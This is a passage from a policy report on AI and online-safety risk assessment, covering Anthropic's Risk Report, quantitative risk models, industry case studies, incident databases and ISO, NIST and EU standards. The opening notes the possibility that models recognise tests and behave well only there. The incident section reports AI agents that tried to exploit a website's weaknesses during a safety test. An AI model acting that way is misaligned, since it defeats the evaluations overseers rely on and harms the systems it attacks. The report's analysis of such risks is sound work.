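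Anthropic makes a similar kind of argument in its *Risk Report* (August 2026). The section on misalignment, meaning models that pursue aims their developers didn't intend, has eight numbered claims. The third is that Anthropic's models are "very unlikely" to have severe misalignment that affects their behaviour everywhere and that Anthropic has failed to notice. Four smaller claims support it, concerning experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately flawed training, how Anthropic trained the current models, and the tests it ran on them. Two of these claims are only that such misalignment is "somewhat unlikely".

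Several moderately reassuring findings can justify a strong conclusion, but only if they wouldn't all be wrong for the same reason. For example, a model that could recognise tests and behave well in them might pass the current assessment, and its predecessors might have passed earlier ones the same way. The limitations Anthropic lists in the report include the possibility that models recognise tests more often than it believes. The numbered structure makes this weakness easier to find but doesn't show how much the conclusion should change.

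### Thresholds or numbers

A capability threshold leaves out much of what determines risk, including who can use the model. Suppose two developers have equally capable models. One lets 200 vetted laboratories use its model, and the other lets anyone download its model. The threshold puts both models in the same tier, but the second gives far more people the chance to do harm.

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray et al., 2025) proposes a six-step method. The modeller defines a scenario, divides it into quantities that someone can estimate, estimates the risk without AI, chooses indicators such as test scores, works out how each quantity varies with those indicators, and combines everything into an estimate of total harm. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Barrett et al., 2025) applies the method to nine kinds of cyberattack, using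 estimates from human experts and from AI models playing the part of experts.

An invented biological example shows both the appeal and the problem. Suppose 20 groups a year seriously try to cause an epidemic, each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success, and a success kills 100,000 people on average. The expected toll is 20 × 0.0001 × 100,000 = 200 deaths a year. If AI makes success 1.4 times as likely, as in the pooled estimate from the novice trial, the toll rises by 80. At the ends of the trial's range, AI would prevent 52 deaths or add 324. (Success at a laboratory task is not the same as success in an attack, so this borrows the trial's figures only to show how a model would use them.)

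The three starting figures are even less certain. Suppose an expert is 90% sure that each figure lies between a tenth of the guess and ten times the guess. If the errors are independent and symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, the product could be too high or too low by a factor of 10^√3, or about 54. The estimate of 200 deaths then becomes a range from about 4 to nearly 11,000. A company acting honestly could use a range that wide to defend almost any decision, and a less honest one could pick the assumptions that suit its launch date.

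Critics also object that attackers adapt, so past rates may not apply. They argue that experts who have never seen such an attack can only guess, and that averaging their guesses doesn't produce data. They add that a risk model leaves out any scenario its makers didn't imagine, although its total may look complete. These are strong reasons not to base a release decision on a single number.

They are weaker reasons to avoid numbers altogether, because a threshold depends on the same guesses. A company that accepts a CB-1 model with filters but demands more for CB-2 has made assumptions about how many people would misuse each and how much damage they could do. To build a numerical model, the company has to write these assumptions down. The numerical model is also useful for narrower questions. If a filter stops 90% of the dangerous help an AI model would otherwise give, it prevents roughly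 90% of the deaths that AI adds, whether the starting toll is 4 or 11,000. The company can therefore compare two filters without knowing the absolute risk, although it can't decide from this alone whether to release the AI model.

In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) recommend that a company first state how much risk is acceptable, as a probability and a severity, then use that figure to help set its capability thresholds, and rely mainly on those thresholds for its decisions. They add that regulators are ultimately better placed than companies to choose the acceptable level. OpenAI's definition of systemic risk already includes a severity, 50 deaths or $1 billion, but no probability. If OpenAI added a maximum yearly probability, outsiders could ask whether its tiers are strict enough to keep the risk below that maximum.

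## Collections of case studies

Several organisations collect case studies of digital and AI harms. There is some experience of most of these harms, although there has been no AI-assisted epidemic. A worked example can show a new team how to carry out an assessment. A graded example can help the team calibrate its judgement, which is why Ofcom provides examples of invented services with its guidance. Real cases can also reveal harms that a team would not think of from a list.

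In January 2026, scammers reportedly used an AI-generated image of a missing puppy named Hazel to ask a Florida couple for a vet's fee. Scammers reportedly tried the same trick on another Florida family in April. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists both cases among 148 new entries in a database of AI incidents. Any taxonomy with a heading for fraud covers these scams, but the heading alone is unlikely to make the operator of a lost-pet group realise that the photographs people post there could help a scammer.

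### The World Economic Forum's six cases

The cases in the World Economic Forum's 2023 report all use the same ten headings: a description of the case, its goals, the people it affects, the methods it draws on, the measurements, the relevant laws, the benefits and risks of the approach, the changes that resulted, the resources it took and any other outcomes. The heading on changes is the most useful for judging a method, because authors should report there whether the assessment made a difference.

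| Case | Subject | Changes reported |
|---|---|---|
| DTSP | Self-assessments by ten companies in 2022 | Pooled findings; changes at each company are not public |
| GNI | Reviews of how companies handle government demands | More transparency reports, human rights policies, board oversight and impact assessments |
| New Zealand code | Voluntary commitments by Meta, Google, TikTok, Twitch and Twitter | Information specific to New Zealand in transparency reports |
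| eSafety start-up tool | A questionnaire applied to a fictitious social media service for 13- to 18-year-olds | What the questionnaire *would* reveal |
| Online game | A child safety assessment by the consultancy Crisp | Seven groups of safety measures |
| Search engine | Microsoft's method for assessing AI | A description of the engine's defences |

None of the six cases contains a figure for how much any harm fell.

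The Forum doesn't name an author for each case, but five of the cases probably come at least partly from the organisations whose methods they describe, because all of those organisations had lead authors on the report. The exception is the New Zealand code. Netsafe, the non-profit that developed it, is not listed as a contributor, though two of the code's signatories, Meta and Google, had lead authors.

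Insiders can supply details an outsider would not get, such as the weak points of a confidential client's game. But they also choose which cases to describe, and no one in this collection describes a failed assessment. The cases are therefore more useful for learning what an assessment involves than for judging whether assessments work.

### The DTSP's practices and the 2022 results

The DTSP's 35 practices fall under five commitments. Two of the enforcement practices have three parts each.

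| Commitment | Practices |
|---|---|
| Development (9) | Abuse pattern analysis; consulting trust and safety staff; accountability; feature evaluation; risk assessment; feedback before launch; evaluation after launch; user feedback; user controls |
| Governance (7) | Policies and standards; user-focused product management; community rules; user input; external consultation; document interpretation; community self-regulation |
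| Enforcement (9) | Roles, infrastructure and tools; training; staff wellness; advanced detection; user reporting; prioritisation, appeals and external reporting; flagging processes; work with third parties; work with industry partners |
| Improvement (5) | Effectiveness testing; process alignment; resource allocation; external collaboration; remedies |
| Transparency (5) | Transparency reports; notice to users; complaint intake; support for researchers; indicators inside the product |

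The DTSP calls its practices the first attempt to articulate "current industry efforts". The list therefore records what companies already did, and a company could follow all of it without evidence that the practices reduce harm. Some practices also don't suit every service. A file storage company, for example, has little use for community self-regulation.

Before an assessment, the DTSP assigns the company to one of three levels of depth, based on the organisation's size (revenue and number of employees) and the product's impact (number of users and any features that add risk or complexity). A dating app with 20 employees and two million users would rank low on size but high on impact. This approach is meant to spare small companies an assessment that only large ones could afford.

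The company then gathers information, identifies the relevant practices and risks, assesses the practices, tests its controls and reports the results. It rates each practice on the five-level maturity scale:

1. *Ad hoc*: the work is incomplete, informal or inconsistent.
2. *Repeatable*: the company does the work, but without a standard process.
3. *Defined*: the company has a documented process.
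4. *Managed*: the company also reviews the process regularly and uses feedback to correct weaknesses.
5. *Optimized*: the practice promotes trust and safety "in every aspect", and the company keeps improving it with new ideas and technology.

A company that lets whoever is free answer appeal emails would be at level 1. One with a written procedure for appeals would be at level 3, and one that also checks every few months why appeals succeed would be at level 4.

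The ten companies that rated themselves in 2022 took up to several months to do so. They gave their highest ratings to core content moderation: having teams responsible for content policy, publishing the rules, building systems to enforce them, and telling users when the company acts against their posts. A trust and safety team can largely do these things on its own. Three of the least mature practices involved listening to users and outsiders, and support for academic researchers came last. The companies were also better at using risk assessments to develop products than to decide where to put staff and money as new risks emerged.

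The low ratings are more believable than the high ones, since a company has little reason to invent a weakness. The results are otherwise hard to interpret because some companies assessed one product, others assessed a central safety team, and some skipped whole commitments. Pooling the ratings also hides differences between companies. If nine companies rated their appeals at level 4 and one rated them at level 1, the average would still be 3.7, and users of the tenth company's service could not tell that its rating was low.

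*The Merits of Industry Collaboration* (2022), a commentary from the US think tank R Street, credits the DTSP with sharing more than the industry usually does, but objects that readers learn little about any single company and can't check the findings. R Street calls third-party assessments the "bare minimum" for further legitimacy, and wants research into which practices matter before anyone bases a certificate on them. The DTSP had already promised outside assessments. A World Economic Forum article about the DTSP (2022) conceded that the public would be right to be sceptical of a process run only by companies.

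The method has since gained status faster than it has gained outside checks. It became an international standard in June 2025, but ISO/IEC's *Information technology — The safe framework* (2025) is for a company's internal use and does not cover recommendations on public reporting. According to the *topDNS Best Practice Series* (2026), a webinar record from the German internet industry association eco, DTSP staff presented the method in February 2026 as guidance, not as a certification scheme. The record calls the DTSP a "multi-stakeholder initiative". Two months later Farzaneh Badiei, the DTSP's head of outreach, told Tews (2026), in *Building a Global Standard for Trust and Safety*, that it was "an industry consortium" that consults civil society, not a multi-stakeholder initiative. Badiei's description fits better, because full membership is open only to companies that operate services.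 The DTSP has also published guidance on age assurance and on the use of AI in moderation.

### Reviews by the GNI, a national code and a questionnaire

The GNI allows more outside scrutiny than the DTSP. Its independent reviews take place every three years and include interviews with a company's staff. Board members form study groups and send the assessors questions before the board meets to judge the company. The last cycle before the Forum's report covered 11 companies.

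The assessors work from a toolkit of questions, including how the company decides whether a new product or country needs a full human rights impact assessment or only a routine check. For example, an assessor could ask what the company did before it started storing users' messages in a country whose police often demand them, and ask to see its records of this.

This is much stronger evidence than a self-rating, though it has gaps. The GNI acknowledges that material can be out of date by the time the board sees it. Assessments based on human rights may also miss the cumulative effect of something that happens millions of times but is too small each time to count as a violation. The public sees only the reports published at the end of each cycle, not the confidential material. The case study also credits the GNI with 15 years of improvements, such as transparency reporting, without comparing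 its members with other companies.

The Global Network Initiative (GNI) and the Digital Trust & Safety Partnership (DTSP) now co-host an annual forum on risk assessment. According to the GNI's *2026 Rights & Risks Forum Event Report* (2026), participants broadly agreed that regulators should build on practices based on frameworks such as those of the two hosts.

The New Zealand code covers seven themes, from child sexual exploitation to disinformation. Each company decides which of the code's 13 outcomes and 45 measures are relevant to it and reports on them every year to an administrator. A committee can recommend that the administrator publicly name a company or end its membership. Companies are encouraged to report figures such as the number of posts they removed and the number of people who took part in education programmes. Both figures could rise every year while New Zealanders saw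 just as much abuse. According to the case study, each new national code also makes the rules less consistent from country to country.

eSafety's start-up tool is the quickest of the six. One to three people answer 21 questions in two to three hours, and putting the findings into practice may take three to six months. The report ranks the gaps it finds. In the fictitious example, having no community rules is more urgent than having no transparency report, because the company can't enforce rules it hasn't written. Ten of the questions help with identifying risks and only three with repairing harm. (Some questions count towards more than one stage.) The case includes a frank criticism, that the tool may not give a start-up enough help to write its policies. But a fictitious company has no real users, so the example can show how the tool works and nothing about whether it protects anyone.

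### A game where adults and children play together

In April 2019 Crisp, now part of the risk consultancy Kroll, assessed a 3D online game for a confidential client. The game had an age rating of 12, and players could design their own characters, objects and missions. The consultants followed a player's experience from registration onwards and examined 19 areas for risks to children, especially child sexual abuse material. The table groups their main findings. Crisp listed risks and measures separately, so some pairings of risks with measures are inferred.

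| Part of the game | Risks found | Measures chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Registration | No check of email addresses; several accounts on one device | Stronger registration, or a restricted area for unregistered users; fewer accounts per device |
| Meeting other players | Adults and children share the same spaces; players can contact anyone in the region they choose | Fewer invitations to strangers; analysis of who is connected to whom; a filter that removes minors' locations, phone numbers and online names from chats |
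| Private contact | Invitation-only rooms and private audio; strangers on a joint mission can chat privately | A limit on how quickly new players can approach strangers |
| Progress and status | Players can buy advancement from the moment they register | Features and contact requests that unlock with time played |
| Players' own content | Players can put their own pictures on objects; only basic checks on uploads | Constraints on uploads, such as the file type |
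| Gifts | Players can give each other items, including rare ones with monetary value | No gifts to minors or from strangers |
| Money | Players can convert game currency into real money and back | None listed; the company already had teams for fraud and money laundering |
| Public rankings | Everyone can compare players | None listed |

The company also adopted policies on adult sexual content, for instance on people who said they were adults and discussed sexual roleplay.

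Several of these features are harmless separately, but together they would let an adult join a mission with a child, invite the child into a private room, offer a rare sword as a present, and return under a new account after a ban. The team would probably have identified the private rooms from a general list. The gift of a sword is easier to miss, and no condition in Ofcom's grooming table mentions gifts.

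Crisp calls the system of unlocking features "trust laddering". It works against an offender who creates a fresh account after each ban, because every new account starts at the bottom, and the limit on accounts per device makes it harder to prepare spare accounts. It is less effective against someone who enjoys the game and will play for a month before approaching anyone.

The Forum presents this as a case about virtual reality, but the devices listed are desktop computers and tablets. Crisp's framework includes headsets, but for this game the consultants assessed only basic hardware risks, such as the tablet's camera. The case is therefore of little use to a company that wants to know whether an assault on a child's avatar is worse when the child is wearing a headset.

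The reported results are mainly changes inside the company. The findings helped it make a business case for a trust and safety team, gave it a map of its riskiest areas, and improved its understanding of how game design affects children. The initial and continuing work took one or two full-time employees, and Crisp recommends a review every six months. The case study omits the template's headings on measurement and law, and doesn't report whether fewer adults approached children afterwards. The company could have counted private contacts between new adult accounts and minors before and after the change, although its weak registration process would have made the ages unreliable.

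### A search engine facing data voids and sudden events

A *data void* is a search term for which there is little or no good material. If a hoaxer invents a disease and publishes ten pages about it, anyone who searches for its name will find only those pages, because no doctor has had a reason to write about it. A similar problem arises when a terrorist livestreams an attack and thousands of people search for the video before reliable reports exist.

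Microsoft's case examines three features that could help: automatic detection of harmful pages, automatic demotion of them in the results, and controls that let staff step in. It describes the features as theoretical. The assessment found different risks in each:

- **Detection.** Training material for AI is scarcer in some languages and cultures, so the system may work worse there. In a sudden event there is little time, and the people who post harmful material may be racing to get around the defences.
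- **Demotion.** Mistakes could hide lawful pages. If a group of users flags pages maliciously, the system could learn to suppress them, which may infringe human rights when the authors or readers belong to a group already at risk.
- **Staff controls.** People can't judge material well in a language and culture they don't know, and finding and training those who can is slow and expensive.

Reducing either of the first two risks can increase the other. A system tuned to catch a massacre video within minutes will also catch more news reports and eyewitness accounts, and staff who could correct these mistakes are scarcest in the languages where detection is weakest. According to the assessment, results would not differ significantly between users with named, pseudonymous and anonymous accounts.

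The measures are called "defensive search". The engine ranks credible sites higher and doubtful ones lower, and stops suggesting search terms that could lead people to harm. Staff can act on individual complaints or on whole subjects such as elections, medicines and COVID-19. Sites that use spam techniques can drop in the ranking or disappear from the results. Microsoft also requires a privacy assessment and threat modelling, in which engineers work out how an attacker might abuse the system.

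The case includes no results. According to the case, measures of effectiveness "would be developed", but "details were not shared". Readers can learn which questions to ask, especially about languages and wrongly demoted pages, but not whether demotion hid more hoaxes than honest pages. To find out, reviewers could judge the top results for a sample of rare searches with the feature on and off, and count how many good pages it pushed down.

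### Two collections of AI incidents

Incident databases record harms, often without any risk assessment. The AI Incident Database, run by the non-profit Responsible AI Collaborative, collects harms and near harms from AI systems in use, and is modelled on similar databases in aviation and computer security. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, runs the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which separates *incidents*, in which harm has occurred, from *hazards*, in which harm is plausible but hasn't occurred.

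| | AI Incident Database | OECD monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Numbering had reached 1828 by mid-November 2026 | About 19,565 incidents and hazards by 2 December 2026 |
| Where entries come from | Public submissions and editors' own research | News articles that software collects |
| Who decides what to include | Editors | Mostly software |
| Coding | Several taxonomies, plus editors' themes | Filters such as severity and type of harm |

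The first database groups all reports about one event under a single incident number. Many of its sources are newspapers, but not all. Entry 1828 is based on a report by Epoch AI, a research organisation, about AI agents that tried to exploit weaknesses in its website during a safety test by another company. Other recent entries draw on a Japanese city's notice about an autonomous bus that hit a wall and a New York medical school's letter to its patients. Most titles include "reportedly", "allegedly" or "purportedly", which indicates that the editors haven't established the facts themselves.

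The monitor relies on Event Registry, a company that processes over 150,000 news articles a day and groups those about the same event, according to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. AI then writes a reason for each label, such as "hazard". In one OECD example from September 2026, an article discussed how people might misuse AI for espionage and cyberattacks. The software classed it as a hazard because nothing had happened yet. The monitor's total can therefore include articles that only warn of possible harm.

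This difference in method explains much of the difference in size. The monitor grew by about 1,900 entries between mid-September and early December 2026, or roughly 25 a day. The AI Incident Database added about two a day between August and mid-November.

The OECD has also written a common reporting framework, with a shared definition of an incident. The OECD's *AI Incidents* explains that the framework is meant to make reports from different countries compatible, so that governments and companies can learn from one another's failures. The monitor complements the framework and can start before anyone files a report, but its information is limited to what journalists have written.

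Other projects reuse the entries. Researchers at MIT use language models to sort the AI Incident Database's reports under five taxonomies so that policymakers can follow trends. Nobody reviews the classifications by hand, so the models need to be checked, and MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot that compared eight of them with expert reviewers. The AI Index, a widely read yearly statistical report, also publishes the database's annual totals. *AI incident and benchmark trends*, by the consultancy RockCyber, cites the Index's figures of 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025. But TechRound, a business news site, reports that Cybernews found 346 incidents for 2025 in the same database, 179 of them involving deepfakes. One likely reason for the difference is that the editors keep adding older events. More than 30 of the entries they created between May and July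 2026 concern incidents from 2025.

### What incident counts measure

Atherton, the database's lead editor, warns readers not to treat clusters of entries as measures of how often harm occurs. For example, after reports of AI-generated videos around Kosovo's election, Atherton searched back through the local press. As a result, 14 of the 25 new entries on political influence between May and July 2026 come from Kosovo, a country with fewer than two million people. The search skewed the count, but it was worth doing because the international press had largely ignored these cases.

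News coverage also favours failures that people can see, as Huwyler's sample of incidents suggested. The same batch contains 18 incidents with robots, self-driving cars and other physical systems, and five that concern jobs, prices and profiling. If newspapers reported half of all robot accidents but only 1 in 10,000 unfair rejections of job applicants, those 18 and five entries would stand for 36 accidents and 50,000 rejections. (The reporting rates are invented, but nobody knows the real ones.)

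Entries also differ in how much harm they describe, though each counts once in the total. One covers a woman in Ontario who reportedly lost $14,000 to a fake video of the YouTube star MrBeast. Another covers a Taiwanese romance scam that allegedly used voice-changing software to defraud more than 20,000 people of at least US$28 million.

Comparing incidents with the volume of AI news doesn't show whether harm is increasing. The OECD notes on the monitor's website that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news, while *AI incidents analysis and trends* (2026), a conference presentation about the monitor, reports a stable rate. Either could be true while harm increased. If incidents doubled from 100 to 200 but other AI stories more than doubled because of a stock market boom, the share would fall. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) uses the data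 more carefully. It sorts the reports into 14 themes and tracks whether each theme's share of coverage is rising, falling or intermittent, which measures media attention.

Risk assessors can most safely use an incident as proof that something can happen. A company planning an AI voice feature can search for voice-cloning scams, read how the criminals found their victims, and check whether its own product would have stopped the scams. It then has to use other evidence, such as its own tests and user surveys, to estimate how likely such scams are. As with user complaints, finding no incidents does not prove that there is no harm.

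## How the frameworks compare with ISO, NIST and other standards

A social media company assessing the safety of its direct messages probably already follows several standards, perhaps one for financial controls, another for security and a third for AI. It can reuse some of that work directly in the safety assessment, but only if it knows what each standard governs and whose risks it covers.

### What each standard governs

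*ISO 31000*, from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), is the most general of the standards and describes how any organisation can manage any kind of risk. The organisation first sets the scope and the criteria for judging risks. It then identifies its risks, analyses how likely and how serious they are, compares the results with its criteria (a step ISO calls evaluation), and treats the risks that need action. Throughout, it consults people, monitors the results and keeps records. ISO defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives". The objectives are the organisation's own, and the effect can be positive. For a bakery, the uncertain price of flour is a risk even though the price may fall.

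*ISO/IEC 23894* applies the risk management process in ISO 31000 to AI. ISO publishes it jointly with the IEC, its counterpart for electrical technology. The standard follows the structure of ISO 31000 and adds guidance specific to AI, according to ISO/IEC (2024). Both documents contain only guidance, so a company can't be certified for following them.

*ISO/IEC 42001* is a management system standard that covers the policies, responsibilities, resources and checks through which an organisation runs its AI. Accredited bodies issue certificates for it. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (Dhiman, 2026) counts 38 controls under nine objectives and notes that a certificate typically lasts three years, with annual audits. The standard also requires the organisation to assess the impact of any AI system that could seriously affect people or society, and *ISO/IEC 42005* explains how. A company that sells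 an AI tutor could use ISO/IEC 42001 to set out who approves a new version and how the company learns from its mistakes, and ISO/IEC 42005 to examine how the tutor affects the pupils who use it.

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework divides AI risk management into four functions: *govern* (policies, roles and culture), *map* (a system's purpose, setting and possible effects), *measure* (testing and tracking) and *manage* (setting priorities and acting on them). NIST issues no certificates, but its framework has sometimes had legal weight. Dhiman reports that Colorado's original AI law recognised both the NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001 as a basis for a defence, until the state repealed and replaced that law in 2026.

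COSO, a group of five US accounting and finance associations, publishes frameworks for managing risks to the company itself. Its internal control framework helps a company keep its operations, reporting and legal compliance in order, for instance by preventing the employee who approves an invoice from also paying it. Its enterprise risk management framework covers both threats to the company's strategy and opportunities. A board that uses it states a *risk appetite*, meaning the types and amount of risk it will accept in pursuit of value.

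| Standard | Current version | What it governs | Certificate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 31000 | 2018 | Any risk to an organisation's objectives | No |
| ISO/IEC 23894 | 2023; European adoption in 2024 | An organisation's risks from AI | No |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | December 2023 | How an organisation manages its AI | Yes |
| ISO/IEC 42005 | 2025 | The effects of one AI system on people and society | No |
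| NIST framework | 1.0, January 2023, under revision; generative AI profile, July 2024 | AI risks over a system's whole life | No |
| COSO | Internal control, 2013; enterprise risk management, 2017 | A company's controls and the risks to its strategy | No |

### The DTSP's Safe Framework as ISO/IEC 25389

The Safe Framework, the method behind the DTSP's self-assessments, became ISO/IEC 25389 in June 2025. The DTSP wrote the text, and a joint committee of ISO and the IEC adopted it through a procedure for existing specifications from outside groups. The 26-page document is free.

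The document sets no requirements, and ISO/IEC describes it as "a framework of recommendations". A company can fulfil the five commitments through the listed practices or its own alternatives. To assess itself, it uses a questionnaire about its risk profile to help choose how detailed the assessment should be, then works from a bank of questions. It could find all its practices immature and still have carried out the assessment as recommended.

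ISO/IEC also states that the document is not a management system standard, unlike ISO/IEC 42001, and that it leaves information security and privacy to other standards. Its promoters still aim it at a wide range of companies. The webinar record from eco (2026) presents it as a common reference for hosting providers and domain registries, because EU law gives such companies a lot of discretion in how they organise their safety work.

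National standards bodies had raised a more basic problem with the draft. One of the comments ISO/IEC collated was that "safe" was poorly defined, although the whole document depended on it. Korea's standards body asked how the text related to ISO/IEC Guide 51, the guide to writing about safety in standards. Guide 51 defines safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable. To call a service safe in this sense, a company would have to decide how much risk is tolerable, but the published standard has no clause on that.

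### Matching the Forum's stages and Ofcom's steps

Ofcom's four steps draw on ISO 31000, and the World Economic Forum's stages involve much of the same work. The table matches them by what the company does at each point. Many of the matches are partial, and another reader could reasonably place some of them differently.

| ISO 31000 | NIST | World Economic Forum | Ofcom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leadership and responsibilities | Govern | Governance | Step 4 (governance bodies, person responsible) |
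| Consultation | Govern; measure | Identify risk; repair harm | Step 2, as evidence |
| Scope and context | Map | Identify risk | Step 1 |
| Risk criteria | Map; govern (risk tolerance) | – | Partly step 2 (Risk Level Tables) |
| Identification | Map | Identify risk | Step 1 |
| Analysis | Measure | Identify risk | Step 2 |
| Evaluation | Manage (priorities) | Identify risk (ranking) | Step 2 (risk level) |
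| Treatment | Manage | Reduce risk; mitigate harm | Step 3 |
| Monitoring and review | Measure; manage | Report | Step 4 |
| Recording and reporting | Govern | Report | All steps |
| – | Partly measure and manage (appeals) | Repair harm | – |

The clearest gap is in the last row, where ISO 31000 has no step for repair. A company could count counselling for a groomed child as "treatment", which can include reducing the consequences of a risk, but nothing in the process prompts the company to consider it. The consequences that matter in ISO 31000 are those for the organisation's objectives, and a company may meet all of its objectives while the child gets no help.

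Appeals get slightly better coverage. NIST includes them under *measure*, as a way for users and affected communities to contest a system's outcomes, and under *manage*, in the plan for monitoring a system after launch. This would help someone whose account an AI system had wrongly suspended, but NIST's framework would not obviously apply if a human moderator had made the same mistake.

The Forum's framework lacks *risk criteria*, the standards a company sets in advance for deciding whether a risk needs action. For example, the social media company might decide that it will not launch direct messages if more than 5 in 100,000 children a year would receive a sexual approach from an adult stranger. Ofcom partly fills this gap by supplying grades and tying safety measures to them, but it doesn't set a level of residual risk at which a feature has to stay switched off.

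Neither the Forum nor Ofcom asks for a statement of risk appetite, and there is a good reason to be wary of one. A board can stake £10 million of its shareholders' money on a new product, but it can't accept the risk of grooming in the same way, because the child carries that risk while the shareholders get the profit. Still, a company that launches direct messages with some risk remaining has in practice accepted some harm. If it never states how much, outsiders can't dispute the amount, and people inside the company may each assume a different one.

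### How mappings are made and where they mislead

Tables like this one are often called *crosswalks*. To make one, someone takes a requirement from one document, works out what it means, looks for an equivalent passage in the other document, and ideally records how closely the two match.

Few crosswalks show how close each match is, so exact and loose matches look the same. Galdon Clavell and colleagues label each match as exact, close or narrow. They map one risk, that a model leaks personal information, to seven outside frameworks. It is an exact match with a subdomain of the MIT database and a close match with NIST's data privacy heading. The match with the EU AI Act is narrow because the relevant passage concerns attacks on confidentiality, and a model can leak a customer's phone number without being attacked.

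Matching by headings is quicker but causes more mistakes. The draft European standard *Artificial intelligence — Quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (CEN-CENELEC, 2025) has an annex that matches its clauses to those of ISO/IEC 42001. The annex pairs the two clauses numbered 6, both titled "Planning". In ISO/IEC 42001, this clause is where the organisation assesses its AI risks, but in the European draft it covers the risk that the quality management system itself won't work properly. The draft deals with risks to people's health, safety and rights in clause 8. A compliance officer who followed the table could therefore file an assessment of risks to patients under clause 6 of the draft instead of clause 8.

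The same annex makes the opposite error by showing no counterpart in ISO/IEC 42001 for clause 9, on operation and control, although the drafters copied part of that clause word for word from ISO/IEC 42001 and said so in a note. In the draft, "quality" means compliance with the AI Act, whereas in the quality standard ISO 9001 it also includes what customers expect. A further annex still compares the draft with ISO 9001 clause by clause.

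Mistakes grow when people chain one mapping to another. The Forum's *reduce risk* corresponds fairly well to *treatment* in ISO 31000, which corresponds well to what COSO calls *risk response*. ISO and COSO both let an organisation respond to a risk by sharing it, for instance through insurance. Someone who trusted the whole chain could conclude that insurance against lawsuits over grooming reduces the risk of grooming, when it only reduces the company's loss and leaves children as exposed as before.

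### Dhiman's comparison of ISO/IEC 42001, NIST and the AI Act

The most detailed recent comparison is Dhiman's, published in August 2026. Dhiman read the official texts alongside practitioners' guides and academic work, and extracted what each contained about principles, roles, stages, risk, controls and evidence. He then matched these elements across the three documents and sorted them into five layers for comparison and eight subject areas, such as data, human oversight and accountability. He illustrates how a company would use the result with two invented cases: a tool that helps radiologists decide which scans to read first, and a system for scoring borrowers.

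He finds that all three documents treat the work as continuous and put risk management at its centre. They all call for documentation and human oversight, and they increasingly cover suppliers. A company can therefore keep one set of controls and records for all three.

The differences limit how far records made for one standard or law can be used for another. According to Dhiman, the AI Act governs a system and the parties responsible for it, ISO/IEC 42001 governs an organisation, and the NIST framework governs the work of managing risk. A bank's good company-wide policy on training data may satisfy an ISO auditor, for example, but the AI Act also requires evidence about the data used in the bank's credit-scoring system. A control may therefore partly meet several requirements, any of which may need other controls as well.

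The three can also lead to different conclusions about how risky a system is. The AI Act classes credit scoring as high-risk because it is on a list of uses, before anyone has tested a particular system. An assessor using NIST's framework might find that the bank's system leaves little risk after controls. Dhiman recommends recording each conclusion separately, so that a favourable test result doesn't replace the legal category. Separate records also help keep a bad test result from being overlooked when a system is on no list.

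Dhiman acknowledges that nobody has tested the method in a real organisation over time, so the promised savings are unproven. An inconsistency also suggests that the comparison is partly a matter of interpretation. In one table the NIST framework governs "the risk-management function", and in another it governs the AI system in its context of use. Both descriptions are defensible, but a company that chose the first would match NIST's functions to its procedures, while one that chose the second would match them to its products. Dhiman also suggests that the hospital tool's risk management under the AI Act, its NIST results and its ISO/IEC 42005 impact assessment could share one document. This would save work, as long as the people who write it keep the three conclusions separate.

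### Harmonised standards and the presumption of conformity

Neither an ISO certificate nor a good match with NIST's framework shows that a company complies with the AI Act. EU law has its own route to compliance through *harmonised standards*, which are European standards that a recognised standards organisation writes at the European Commission's request. If the Commission is satisfied with the finished text, it publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal. From then on, the Commission explains, a manufacturer that relies on the standard has a *presumption of conformity*, meaning that it counts as compliant with the legislation the standard supports. Using the standard is voluntary, but a provider that doesn't must demonstrate compliance another way.

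The presumption extends only as far as the standard does. The European Commission's request to the standards organisations deals with Articles 9 to 15 of the AI Act, the rules about high-risk systems themselves. The drafting committee planned to cover these rules with several standards, plus one for the provider's quality management system under Article 17:

| Subject | Article | Standard |
|---|---|---|
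| Risk management | 9 | prEN 18228 |
| Quality and governance of data | 10 | prEN 18284 |
| Logging, transparency and human oversight | 12–14 | prEN 18229-1 |
| Accuracy and robustness | 15 | prEN 18229-2 |
| Cybersecurity | 15 | prEN 18282 |
| Quality management system | 17 | EN 18286 |

("prEN" marks a draft. The table gives the numbers as they stood in October 2025.)

EN 18286 was the first to appear. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC temporarily allowed AI standards to skip the final vote if national bodies approved the draft during consultation (CEN-CENELEC, *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, 2025). Comments on an approved draft would wait for the next version. But the draft of EN 18286 fell short on both the number of countries in favour and their share of the population, and it drew 1,288 comments, according to ETUC (2026), the European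 trade union confederation. CEN and CENELEC adopted a revised text on 12 July 2026, and CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced it as the first standard in support of the AI Act. The Commission's decision took effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert. Dhiman's comparison, published two months earlier, reported that no such standard was yet available.

A provider that follows EN 18286 should therefore benefit from the presumption of conformity for its quality management system. However, the 2025 draft covered the duty to include risk management only "subject to use of a risk management system compliant with Article 9", which a provider has to establish separately. The presumption ends if the Commission removes the standard from its list.

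These texts have legal effects, so it matters who writes them. On 27 November 2026 the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to take action on the organisations that develop AI standards (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). Anyone who believes an AI system treated them unfairly has an interest in how a committee decided what counts as good enough.

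### The draft standard for AI risk management

prEN 18228, the standard closest to risk assessment, is still unfinished. National bodies began to consult on it in May 2026. Finland's SFS took comments until 9 July (SFS, 2026), and Germany's DIN ran a public consultation until 11 November (DIN, *AI Risk Management*, 2026). The European Union cited delays in preparing standards in its 2026 amendment to the AI Act, and Dhiman lists these delays among the stated reasons for postponing the rules on high-risk systems.

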